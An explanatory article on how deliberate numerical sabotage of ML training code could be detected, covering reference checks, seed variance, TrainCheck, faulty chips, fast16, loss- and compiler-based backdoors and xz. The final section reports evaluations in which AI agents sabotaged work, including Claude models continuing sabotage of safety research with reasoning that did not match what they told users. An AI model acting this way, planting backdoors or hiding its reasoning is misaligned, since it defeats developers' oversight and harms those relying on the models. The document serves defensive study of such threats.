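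Once exact matching ended, the standard became much looser. For one model with a billion weights, the final losses were almost the same, at 1.3227 and 1.3226. But the model trained with the new software scored 4.3 points lower on a math benchmark, 4.7 points lower on a reasoning benchmark, and 3.5 points higher on a programming benchmark. Because the average fell by less than a point, He and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. These differences may well be due to chance, but a small deliberate change could go unnoticed among them.

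The sequence they used would also work for individual patches. An author could first submit the reorganized code with the old order of addition and show that the results match bit for bit. A second patch would then change only the order of addition or the fusion, and reviewers would compare it with an fp64 reference. This leaves far less code in which a wrong result could be mistaken for rounding error. Splitting the change this way won't always be possible, since some fast kernels have no version that adds in the old order.

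He and colleagues also kept the tests and reference values where the agent writing the code could not edit them. The same restriction would prevent a patch from replacing the reference values it has to match.

### When the reference has the same error

A reference can reveal an error only if it doesn't contain the same error. Suppose the code under test and the reference both call the same function for the gradient of squared error, and a patch removes the factor of 2 from that function. Where the correct gradient is 6, both return 3. Their results match to the last bit, so neither a tighter tolerance nor a bitwise comparison would detect the change.

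Wen and colleagues point out that tools such as nnTrace compare one run of a framework with another run or setting of the same framework, so they can miss a fault in model code that both use. They also report that comparing CPU results with GPU results missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that TransFuzz, another testing tool, had found.

Their own reference is more independent because it shares no kernels with the framework and doesn't split the work across GPUs. However, Hugging Face's code and the three frameworks all run on PyTorch, which generally uses one gradient formula for both CPUs and GPUs, so a wrong formula could affect both the reference and the framework. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when a framework uses Hugging Face's model code directly.

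| Reference | What it shares with the code under test | What it is best at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Same framework on one GPU | Model code, most kernels and PyTorch | Errors in splitting work and communicating |
| Hugging Face code on a CPU | PyTorch, including most gradient formulas | Errors in the framework and GPU kernels |
| The code from before the patch | Everything the patch leaves alone | Any change the patch makes |
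| Separate fp64 code that doesn't use PyTorch | Only the published formula | Wrong formulas, old or new |

The old code is a useful reference for reviewing a patch, even though it shares code with the new version. The shared code can't hide the change as long as each version runs with its own copy of every file the patch touches. If the test installs the patched PyTorch for both versions, both runs include the change and the comparison can't detect it. The comparison also misses errors from earlier patches, because both versions contain them, so a project should occasionally compare against a release from a year or more ago and against an independently written implementation.

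A step check on a few layers won't trigger an error that needs the full model, a certain number of GPUs or a late stage of training. To make the test cases harder to predict, a project could randomly choose a saved state and a batch from a real run after the author submits the patch. Such a replay can still miss faults. Zhou and colleagues describe one that appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine.

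New models are the hardest to check because a second implementation may not exist yet. Wen and colleagues had no Hugging Face code for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so their gradient check produced no result for its layers. An AI model could write a slow, simple reference implementation from the published description. Someone other than the patch's author should supervise this work, and the AI model should not see the patch, because it might copy any mistake in it.

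## Would loss curves and other training records reveal a small degradation?

Comparing single training steps can miss a fault that appears only in a full-size run or only after thousands of steps. The remaining evidence is what the team records during training.

Teams watch the training loss most closely. They also periodically measure the loss on text the model doesn't train on (the validation loss) and run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They track the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, and statistics on the values inside the model, such as the largest attention score.

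Loss curves and other training records show a collapse, though people can be slow to notice it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mention in *Training with Confidence* that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed. A slight degradation is much harder to see. One bug that *TTrace* caught in a single iteration took more than 4,000 iterations to shift the loss by 3%, and at least half of the silent problems at Amazon occurred in runs that passed a stability test. The loss of a slightly damaged model still falls, and because a team usually trains its largest model only once, it has no untampered run from which to judge how much further the loss should have fallen.

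### Wasting 5% of the data

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted a formula for the final loss to the results of more than 400 training runs. The formula is old, and today's models use different data and methods, but it can still illustrate the size of the effect:

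loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For Chinchilla, the paper's model, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, which gives a loss of about 1.937.

Suppose a fault makes 5% of the data useless. D falls to 1.33 trillion, and the last term rises from 0.16316 to 0.16552. This increases the loss by about 0.0024, or 0.12%, and the typical probability the model gives the correct token falls from 14.42% to 14.38%. The exact increase in loss depends on the fitted constants, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, disputed.

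### Variation between random seeds

Two runs of unaltered code also end with different losses if their random seeds differ. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, measured a standard deviation of 0.0036 in loss between repeated runs of models that use about 51 million weights per token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found 0.0082 for a model with 300 million weights and less training data. Both figures are larger than the 0.0024 that the fault would add.

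If a team trained one model with the fault and one without it, and the standard deviation were 0.0036, the difference between them would typically vary by 0.0036 × √2 = 0.0051. The damaged model would then have the lower loss about a third of the time. To separate the two reliably, the team would need several runs of each kind. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the standard formula is

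runs of each kind ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the increase in loss.

| Data wasted | Increase in loss | Runs of each kind if σ = 0.0036 | Runs of each kind if σ = 0.0082 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0024 | 36 | 184 |
| 10% | 0.0049 | 9 | 44 |
| 20% | 0.0105 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 1 | 1 |

At the smaller standard deviation, detecting a fault that wastes 5% of a run's data would take 36 pairs, or 72 complete training runs, which companies are unlikely to pay for. A fault that wasted half of the data would be obvious from one pair, but most teams don't have a pair to compare.

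The standard deviations come from small models, and the spread could be different at 70 billion weights. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that repeating large runs with new seeds is too expensive and proposes instead measuring how much the score varies among the last few saved versions of a single run. However, *What Broke & Why* warns that this variation measures something different and can't replace the spread between independent runs.

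Benchmark scores vary too. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three different seeds. Scores can vary more after fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The choice of questions alone gives a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. For reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* calculates that confirming a 2-point change would take about 99 seeds for each version.

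An unusual result doesn't prove there is a fault, either. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, using nine new seeds for each size. Most runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers.

### Using the same seed twice

A team can remove much of this variation by giving both versions the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resumed training two small models from the same saved state. After 800 to 950 steps, the final losses of fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005. With so little variation, a team would need very few pairs of runs to detect an increase of 0.0024.

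The advantage of same-seed comparisons probably fades in longer runs, because training amplifies small differences. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, changing only the data order gave 0.0072, and changing both gave 0.0082. Either change alone produced almost as much variation as both together. A legitimate patch that only rounds differently could eventually have the same effect as a new seed. If pairing halved the variance of the difference, the team would still need 18 pairs to detect the 5% fault. Same-seed comparisons are therefore most useful over short stretches, started from several points in a real run.

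### Forecasts from smaller runs

Before a large run, teams often train a series of small models, fit a formula like the one above, and use it to forecast the large run's final loss. A final loss well above the forecast suggests that something went wrong.

Comparing a large run's loss with a forecast from small runs won't reveal the degradation if every small run uses the same altered framework. If each one wastes 5% of its data, the constant 410.7 in the fitted formula becomes 416.6 and the other constants stay the same. The forecast for the large run then includes the damage, so the result matches it.

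A forecast based on small runs can reveal a fault that appears only at scale, such as one that affects only very large matrices or runs on thousands of GPUs. The fault doesn't affect the small runs, so the large run's loss ends above the forecast. But the fault has to raise the loss by more than the forecast's error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to small runs and tested it on runs that used more compute, in some cases at least 50 times as much. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew, so an excess of 0.0024 would probably not attract attention.

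Small runs are more useful for comparing two versions of the framework. According to the 2022 formula, wasting 5% of the data raises the loss more for a small model, because it has less data to begin with. For a model with 70 million weights and 5 billion tokens, the loss rises by 0.011, nearly five times as much as for Chinchilla. Two to nine runs with each version would be enough to detect this, depending on which standard deviation applies. Each run takes about 1/280,000 of the computing that Chinchilla needed. Before each new release, a project could run this comparison against an old one, and use the forecasts for faults that appear only at scale.

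A loss below the forecast also needs an explanation. During development, Sengupta's models reached a very low loss because a GPU kernel let each position use information from the next token, which the model was supposed to predict. Tests with narrower models missed the leak. Sengupta exposed it at the real width by changing a later token and checking whether the results for earlier positions changed, which should never happen. A saboteur could exploit such a bug because few people object to a patch that seems to improve the model.

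### Rules that a correct run obeys

The loss averages over everything the model does, so a small fault may not noticeably change it. Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, instead checks rules that should hold at every step. It infers these rules from example programs that train correctly.

TrainCheck first records the function calls in the examples and the changes they make to the model and optimizer. It then generates candidate rules from five templates. One template requires two values to be equal. Another requires one event to happen during another, such as a change to the weights during the optimizer's step. A third requires calls to come in a certain order, such as clearing the old gradients before computing new ones. The other two restrict what goes into a function and what comes out.

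Many rules hold only in some situations. TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where a proposed rule held from those where it failed, and discards the rule if it finds none. Six example programs can yield about 3,000 rules, which Jiang and colleagues cut to 100 before using them in training.

In a test on 20 real silent errors, including a duplicated seed in data loading, the tool TrainCheck detected 18, each within one iteration of the fault's first effect. It missed an error that ended training too early and one that damaged a saved copy of the model. Detectors that looked for spikes, stalled trends or other anomalies in the loss and accuracy caught 2 of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck also helped find six new errors in two widely used libraries.

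TrainCheck's false-alarm rate on programs with no known bugs stayed below 2% when it had learned from five or six examples, and below 5% with two or three. But one fault can trigger many reports. In one investigation, TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, and 48 were irrelevant, such as one flagging a dropout rate that differed from the 0.5 used in an example. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, although very small models took up to 1.6 times as long to train.

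TrainCheck is better at detecting missing steps and mismatched copies than altered arithmetic. It monitors only Python code, not operations inside GPU kernels, and it interferes with PyTorch's compiler. It also stores each array as a short fingerprint, which shows whether two arrays are equal but not how far apart they are. A kernel that makes every result 1% too large on every GPU would break none of its equality rules. For code review, the examples should also run on a trusted release, because otherwise TrainCheck could derive a rule from the altered behavior.

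### The drifting weights in BLOOM-176B

The error that motivated TrainCheck occurred in 2022, during the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The team split most layers across several GPUs, but each GPU kept its own copy of the layer normalization weights, which were too small to be worth splitting. These copies were supposed to stay identical.

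A bug in DeepSpeed's optimizer clipped gradients on only the first GPU for layers that weren't split, so copies of the same weight drifted apart. Suppose two copies of a weight start at 2, the gradient is 4, and clipping reduces it to 1. With the simple optimizer from the one-weight model and a step size of 0.1, the first copy moves to 1.9 and the second to 1.6.

The loss looked normal because each GPU kept working with its own copy. The damage would appear only when someone merged the pieces into one model, which holds only one copy. The developers found the bug after 10 days, while looking into another problem. Jiang and colleagues report the repair time inconsistently, giving 12 days for diagnosis and repair in one part of their paper, 9 days for the repair in another, and 4 days in their conference slides.

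When Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 iterations raised the test loss by 4.7%. TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third iteration, immediately after clipping first took effect. It had inferred the violated rule from a run on only two GPUs with a different optimizer. In that run, 38 comparisons of weights failed for every one that matched, so a tool that kept only common patterns would have discarded the rule. TrainCheck kept it because the matching weights were all labeled as not split.

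### Faulty chips as a natural experiment

Faulty chips provide evidence of how training responds to wrong numbers. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training, and Meta's report that it interrupted Llama 3 training six times in 54 days.

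Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine, keeping everything else fixed so that any difference had to come from the faults. The largest gradient error in a single step was 5.1% of the gradient's size, and on 12 of the machines the error stayed below 2%. In longer training from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was almost identical to that on the healthy one, even as the weights drifted steadily apart.

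Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. In fine-tuning tests, the faulty machines generally changed no more of the model's answers than a new random seed did. But on one machine the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question wrong on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Earlier spikes on two other machines did little lasting harm because training had time to recover. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) also relates the effect of corruption to how stable the training is.

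In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated faults by flipping single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Flipping a mantissa bit, which changes a number by at most half, had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping an exponent bit sometimes affected the loss noticeably, and some of these faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to more than 100. When they tested individual kernels, the weights always changed, but the loss often didn't increase. These faults affected a small part of one GPU in one iteration out of ten, so the results don't show that an error of that size would be harmless if a patch applied it everywhere.

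Xia and colleagues found that errors in attention's queries and keys, which decide how much weight each token gets, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest increase at the end. Errors in the values that attention averages caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. In one test on a Llama model with a billion parameters, corrupting ten numbers at a time raised the final loss by 0.017. A safeguard that watched for sudden spikes in the loss didn't reduce this increase. The increase was easy to measure because they had a fault-free run for comparison.

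Because hardware faults strike at random, usually on one machine, these experiments may understate the harm from a deliberate error of the same size.

### How operators find faulty chips

Large operators do not rely on the loss to find faulty chips. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents of corruption, only three of which had caused a visible failure such as a loss of NaN. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

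One of AEGIS's methods uses sums to check matrix multiplication. Suppose a GPU multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first row of the answer is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying these sums by the first matrix's first row, (1, 2), gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15, which is also 41. If the GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the two totals would differ. AEGIS then repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the results bit for bit.

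Repeating a calculation exposes a faulty chip but not a tampered kernel, which returns the same wrong answer both times. The sums are more promising because they calculate the total in a different way. They could expose a kernel that multiplies incorrectly, provided the error is larger than rounding error and the same patch doesn't also alter the check. AEGIS caught one bug in the training framework that wrote data outside its proper place in memory.

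Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Their system, SDCHunter, gives two groups of machines identical training data and looks for where their results first differ. It could also check patches that shouldn't change the results, as OpGuard does, if one group ran the old code and the other ran the new code. Speed need not be an obstacle, since making training deterministic changed ByteDance's step time by less than 0.01%.

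Rerunning training from a saved state also helps to tell bad hardware from bad code. In one case, engineers did this ten times. The loss spiked in six runs, but not always at the same step, which pointed to a defective GPU. A fault in deterministic code should recur at the same step on any machine of the same type. Engineers tend to suspect the software first, and Zheng and colleagues say they can lose weeks that way. A saboteur might instead blame an odd result on a faulty chip, but rerunning the step on healthy machines would test that claim.

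### Damage to one skill

The average loss is especially poor at revealing damage to a single skill. Suppose 1% of the validation tokens are code in one programming language, and a fault raises the loss on them by 0.2. The average rises by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which is well within the variation between seeds. A team that measured the loss on that language alone would see the full 0.2. Even if the loss on this smaller sample varied by 0.02 between seeds, more than five times Sengupta's figure, the increase would be ten times that variation.

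Scores on narrow tests vary more across seeds than averages over many tasks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the baseline model's score on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points across three seeds, while its average over other tasks differed by 0.5. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds agree less about rare tokens than common ones, and less about content words than function words such as "the". A team therefore needs to know how much each test's score normally varies before it can interpret a drop.

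If a team runs many tests, a few will fail by chance even when nothing is wrong. The team can repeat a failed test with new questions to check whether the choice of questions caused the failure. To rule out an unlucky random seed, it has to train again with a different seed, perhaps using a smaller model.

Teams should break down the validation loss by text length, position in the text and token frequency, as well as by subject. GPU kernels process long and short texts differently, whatever their subject, and a fault in the table of word vectors might affect only some tokens. The breakdown takes almost no extra computing, because the validation run already calculates a loss for every token.

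These breakdowns can also partly make up for the lack of an identical run without the change. If the loss on short texts matches the forecast but the loss on long texts is 0.05 above it, the short texts serve as a comparison within the same run. The team can then train small models on long texts with the old and new versions of the framework to see whether a patch caused the gap.

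## Would an attacker choose this route?

At least one attacker has put great effort into making technical software give wrong numbers. *fast16* (SentinelOne, April 2026) describes malware from about 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations. The malware is the closest known precedent for numerical tampering with training code, although its developers never had to get a patch past a reviewer.

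### Malware that changed simulation results

The fast16 malware had two main parts. One was a program that copied itself to other Windows machines on the same network. The other was a driver that loaded at startup and changed certain programs in memory as Windows read them from disk.

The driver picked out programs built with Intel's compiler and searched them for machine-code patterns, using a table of 101 rules. Most of the rules redirected the program or recorded where it kept its data. One injected routine did floating-point arithmetic, which is unusual for malware. It scaled the values in three arrays, so the simulation still ran but gave wrong results.

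Engineers could normally expose such a fault by repeating the calculation on a second machine. But fast16 could spread to that machine too, and both would give the same wrong answer. A reference used to check a training step would also miss the change if it shares the altered code.

SentinelOne ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which analyzes buildings; and MOHID, which models water. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, which also simulates explosions.

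According to Symantec, the tampering began only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter, which uranium reaches only when a nuclear weapon compresses it. In LS-DYNA, the tampering then reduced the reported stress linearly, from 100% of its true value at that density to 1% at a density of 60. At a density of 33, the reported stress would have been about 90% of the true value.

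An error of 10% is much too large to pass for rounding. It could stay hidden because it was rare. A simulated car crash would have come out right, and so would nearly any test the software's makers were likely to run. A condition like fast16's would be visible in a patch's diff.

### Disagreement over fast16

Nobody knows how well fast16 worked. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the software, and the attackers seem to have added a group for an older build after covering a newer one. Perhaps the engineers distrusted the new version and went back to the older one, so the attackers added rules for it.

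The Chinese security company Antiy accepts the technical findings but objects to how SentinelOne presented them. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* attributes fast16 to the United States and argues that SentinelOne published its findings in alarming language, at a time of high tension with Iran, to intimidate America's opponents. SentinelOne notes that the name fast16 appears in leaked files from the US National Security Agency but does not say who wrote the malware.

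Antiy also disputes SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, but Antiy dates its first attack to 2008. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, which is closer to Antiy's view. But Antiy is probably wrong about the size of the errors. It describes changes in the fifth or sixth significant digit, while Symantec's later analysis of the code found reductions to between 1% and 42% of the true value.

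Both sides of the argument about motives agree that somebody built fast16 to corrupt calculations. But fast16 was installed as malware, and the makers of LS-DYNA did not take patches from the public, so an outsider could not have submitted a change for review. The case shows that a well-resourced attacker thought producing wrong numbers was worth years of work, but not whether a reviewer would have noticed them.

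*GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrates a modern equivalent. The attack changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library while the library was in GPU memory, which reduced the accuracy of machine learning models in general. Changing branches at random had failed in 1,000 attempts over 24 hours, so the attack depended on choosing the right one. The attack needs no patch, and users can't normally inspect code in GPU memory. But it doesn't affect the source code or other machines, so comparing results with a clean machine should reveal it.

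### Backdoors through the loss

Research on training code has mainly studied backdoors. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) assumes an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss and never sees the training data or the finished model. The altered code creates examples containing a trigger and adds the attacker's task to the loss, so the model learns it alongside its normal task.

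| Normal task | What the backdoor did | Accuracy on the normal task, without and with the backdoor | Success at the hidden task, without and with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in photos | Labeled any photo with a small pattern as a hen | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Judging whether movie reviews are positive | Called any review that named the director Ed Wood positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |
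| Counting faces | Identified four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

Accuracy on the normal task hardly changed, so a team that measured only that would have seen nothing wrong. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also evaded three kinds of backdoor detector, and doing so lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

At the time, three of the most popular PyTorch code repositories tested only the shape of the loss, meaning its dimensions. Such a test would accept a loss of 250 instead of 2.5 in the one-weight model, because both are single numbers. Checking the loss's value on a few fixed examples would be a simple improvement.

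Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own defense uses the computational graph, a record of the operations that produce the loss. An expert checks and signs the graph once, and a program then compares it with the actual graph at every training step. The backdoor needs extra passes through the model, so the actual graph would not match the signed one. This defense assumes that the attacker can't alter the signed graph or any code besides the loss. It would not detect a factor of 2 missing from a gradient formula, because the operations that produce the loss would be the same.

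The extra passes make training slower and use more memory, although a team would notice only if it knew what was normal for its setup. The attack also takes far more code than a wrong constant, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say reviewers can find it by reading the code. The attack therefore supports the view that changing the arithmetic alone is a poor way to plant a backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes a similar attack on reinforcement learning through an altered library, which also uses code written for the purpose.

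### Backdoors through the compiler

Compilers are a subtler route because they routinely change rounding. A classifier scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. If the top two scores are 2.000001 and 2.000000, a rounding difference of 0.000002 in one of them can change the answer.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes models built to exploit the small numerical differences that compilers introduce. On ordinary models, the compilers changed outputs by less than about a millionth. The backdoor's trigger does nothing until an official, unmodified compiler prepares the model for use. In tests on six image models and three compilers, the trigger worked more than 96% of the time after compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the models before compilation.

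A search of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with found patterns in 31 of them that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. The name "natural triggers" makes these patterns sound more sinister than they are, because the search targeted inputs for which the model's top answers scored almost equally, and the patterns were fairly large.

The proposed defenses are incomplete. Further training reduced the deliberate backdoor's success to 5–24%, still above chance, and existing compiler verification checks for logical errors but treats rounding differences as normal. The attack can also become less effective when the compiler uses different kernels. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for verifying compiler optimizations, reports attack success of 71% and 84% with the PyTorch compiler's default kernels, but 31% and 21% with automatically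 tuned ones. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) studies triggers that depend on numerical differences between chips.

These attacks require the attacker to supply the finished model, so someone who can change only a training framework can't set a rival's weights to exploit a rounding difference. A malicious change to the compiler is a more direct concern. *ImpNet* (2022) showed that such a change can insert a backdoor that no audit of the training data or the model's design would find, and urged compiler developers to watch their source code closely.

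### What the attacker would gain

The main attraction of a patch to PyTorch or Megatron-LM is that one accepted change could affect many organizations, including some whose own networks are too well defended to break into.

Deniability is another reason to choose this route. The Minnesota affair showed that developers can misjudge intent in both directions, and a saboteur can always claim to have made a mistake. This could appeal to governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects states to consider quietly degrading a rival's training so that the finished model performs worse than expected, and compares this with Stuxnet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and cites past operations against nuclear programs in Germany, Iran and North Korea.

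But an error small enough to stay hidden may do little damage. Suppose a fault wastes 5% of the data in a rival's 90-day training run. By the earlier estimate, a fault that small could easily go unnoticed in the final loss. Yet the rival could make up for the wasted data by training for 90 / 0.95 = 94.7 days, less than five days longer. A fault that wasted 20% would add about 22 days, but it would be much easier to confirm.

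Discovery of the fault could delay the rival more than the fault itself. The rival would have to find the cause, decide whether to keep the model, and perhaps re-examine the saboteur's earlier patches, as Linux developers did with the university's patches. A saboteur who only wants to cause delay might accept discovery, but would probably lose deniability.

### What would put an attacker off

GitHub keeps a permanent record of a public patch, including the account that submitted it and the discussion, so the patch has to get past later reviewers as well as the first ones. AI reviewers are improving quickly, and a project can run each new one over old patches. A contributor caught once would also draw attention to all their earlier work.

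The effect of a numerical change is hard to predict. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis, argues that an operation like fast16 is almost impossible without knowing nearly every internal detail of the target system. Someone who submits a patch to PyTorch may not know a rival's model, optimizer settings or hardware, and can't watch the run. The Adam optimizer might cancel the error, or the run might diverge on the first day.

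Many large companies train on private copies of a framework, called forks, or stay on one version for months. A patch might reach them after a training run has finished, or not at all. Suppose the patch must pass review, reach the rival's fork before anyone fixes it, apply to the rival's settings, and do real harm. If each step had an independent 50% chance, the plan would work one time in 16.

The attacker's own side may use the same framework and be harmed by the change. A government could warn its companies, but each warning could leak. If a company quietly corrected the code in its own fork, the correction would look odd to any engineer who compared the fork with the public version.

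### What it cost to gain trust at xz

The 2024 backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools used across Linux, shows how much work it can take to become a trusted contributor. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches in late 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overstretched maintainer to accept help. After becoming a co-maintainer, Jia Tan released the backdoor in February 2024, more than two years after the first patch.

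The backdoor could have given the attacker control of many servers. It lasted about five weeks, until Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz.

Even with a maintainer's powers, the attacker avoided showing reviewers the whole attack. They disguised the malicious code as test data and left the script that activated it out of the public repository, including it only in the packaged releases, which few people compared with the source.

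Numerical tampering would need no hidden program and might not cause the slowdown that alerted Freund. But gaining influence over PyTorch would be harder than over a project with one tired volunteer, because companies pay many of PyTorch's developers. An attacker would also struggle to justify two years of work for an uncertain reduction in model quality when the same position could provide access to thousands of machines.

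### Cheaper routes

An attacker with stolen credentials for a company's training cluster could change one run directly, without submitting a patch. They could also see the model and the results, and would not harm other users of the framework.

An attacker could also poison the training data instead. *AI Integrity* (2026) separates sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, and ranks data poisoning as the main route for attacks on a model's integrity. That ranking is more convincing for subversion than for sabotage, because harmful text can teach a model to respond in a particular way to a particular trigger.

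An attacker can avoid source review altogether by tampering with the build, the process that turns source code into the program people install. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which researchers altered one small tool among the programs used to build NixOS, a version of Linux. The altered tool modified other programs and passed the change on to new copies of itself, even though the source code of those copies was clean. Building the same release from independent starting tools and comparing the results could expose this.

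Packages that a framework depends on are easier targets. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an incident with PyTorch's nightly builds. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name of one of PyTorch's own components, and for several days some users installed it instead of the real one. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes how a package that promises faster models could register itself as an extension to PyTorch or similar software. Pinning each dependency to an exact, verified file would block a substituted package, and an approved list of extensions would help against packages that register themselves.

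The fake PyTorch package collected files and system information but did not alter training. Theft is a more obvious use of such access than making a model slightly worse, because the attacker can see what was stolen. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) studies how compromised training tools could leak private training data, and *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) does the same for secrets in fine-tuning data. Even research attacks that use numerical code, such as *DiffusionHijack* (2026), which works through a random number generator, usually aim to control the output, and a general loss of quality would not achieve that.

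### Who might still try

| Attacker | Access | Likely aim | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Hackers, recruited insiders and long-term false identities | Delay a rival, or control its models | Years |
| Rival company | Employees who already contribute to shared frameworks | Slow a competitor | Limited, because exposure would bring lawsuits |
| Insider | Private code, training runs and results | Revenge, money, or obeying someone who applies pressure | Days to months |
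| AI coding agent | Whatever its operator allows | A planted instruction, its operator's aim or one of its own | Little within a task, but it may write many patches |

States have the patience for an operation like the xz backdoor, but they also have more alternatives than other attackers. A state that wanted to damage one company would probably do better to recruit an employee there than to place a contributor in PyTorch. A malicious patch to PyTorch would make more sense if the state wanted to slow a whole country's AI developers and its own developers used a different framework.

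A rival company has easier access to the code, since the big technology companies employ many framework developers. But it probably trains its own models with the same code and has the most to lose if a court sees its employees' messages.

Insiders at a company with a private framework are the most plausible users of a malicious patch. They know which version the next run will use and can watch the patch's effect, and there is no public record. The ByteDance case partly fits this description. TechNode (2024) reported that the company sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology from its former intern. The company said the interference had affected a research project but no official ones. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* adds that ByteDance rejected rumors of losses involving thousands of GPUs. If ByteDance's account is right, a junior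 insider with a grievance was able to disrupt a project for weeks but did only limited harm.

### AI agents as saboteurs

For AI agents, researchers can measure behavior directly. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated work settings that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they were overeager and played a role too enthusiastically or pursued their goal too hard. When Lindner and colleagues made the settings more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehavior, the rate fell close to zero.

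Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). None sabotaged the work unprompted. The researchers then placed the models partway through tasks where earlier actions had begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it told the user.

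*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes three ways the institute varied these scenarios. Some tasks concerned safety and others general research. The research was sometimes on the tested model itself, which gave it a possible reason to resist, and sometimes on another model. The tested model worked either alone or with a user.

The results are reassuring about agents that start with an ordinary task, but a model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested, and Opus 4.7 Preview raised that possibility unusually often. Newer models may also behave differently. The tests covered sabotage in general, and an agent that would refuse to delete a colleague's results might still accept a small numerical change described as an optimization.

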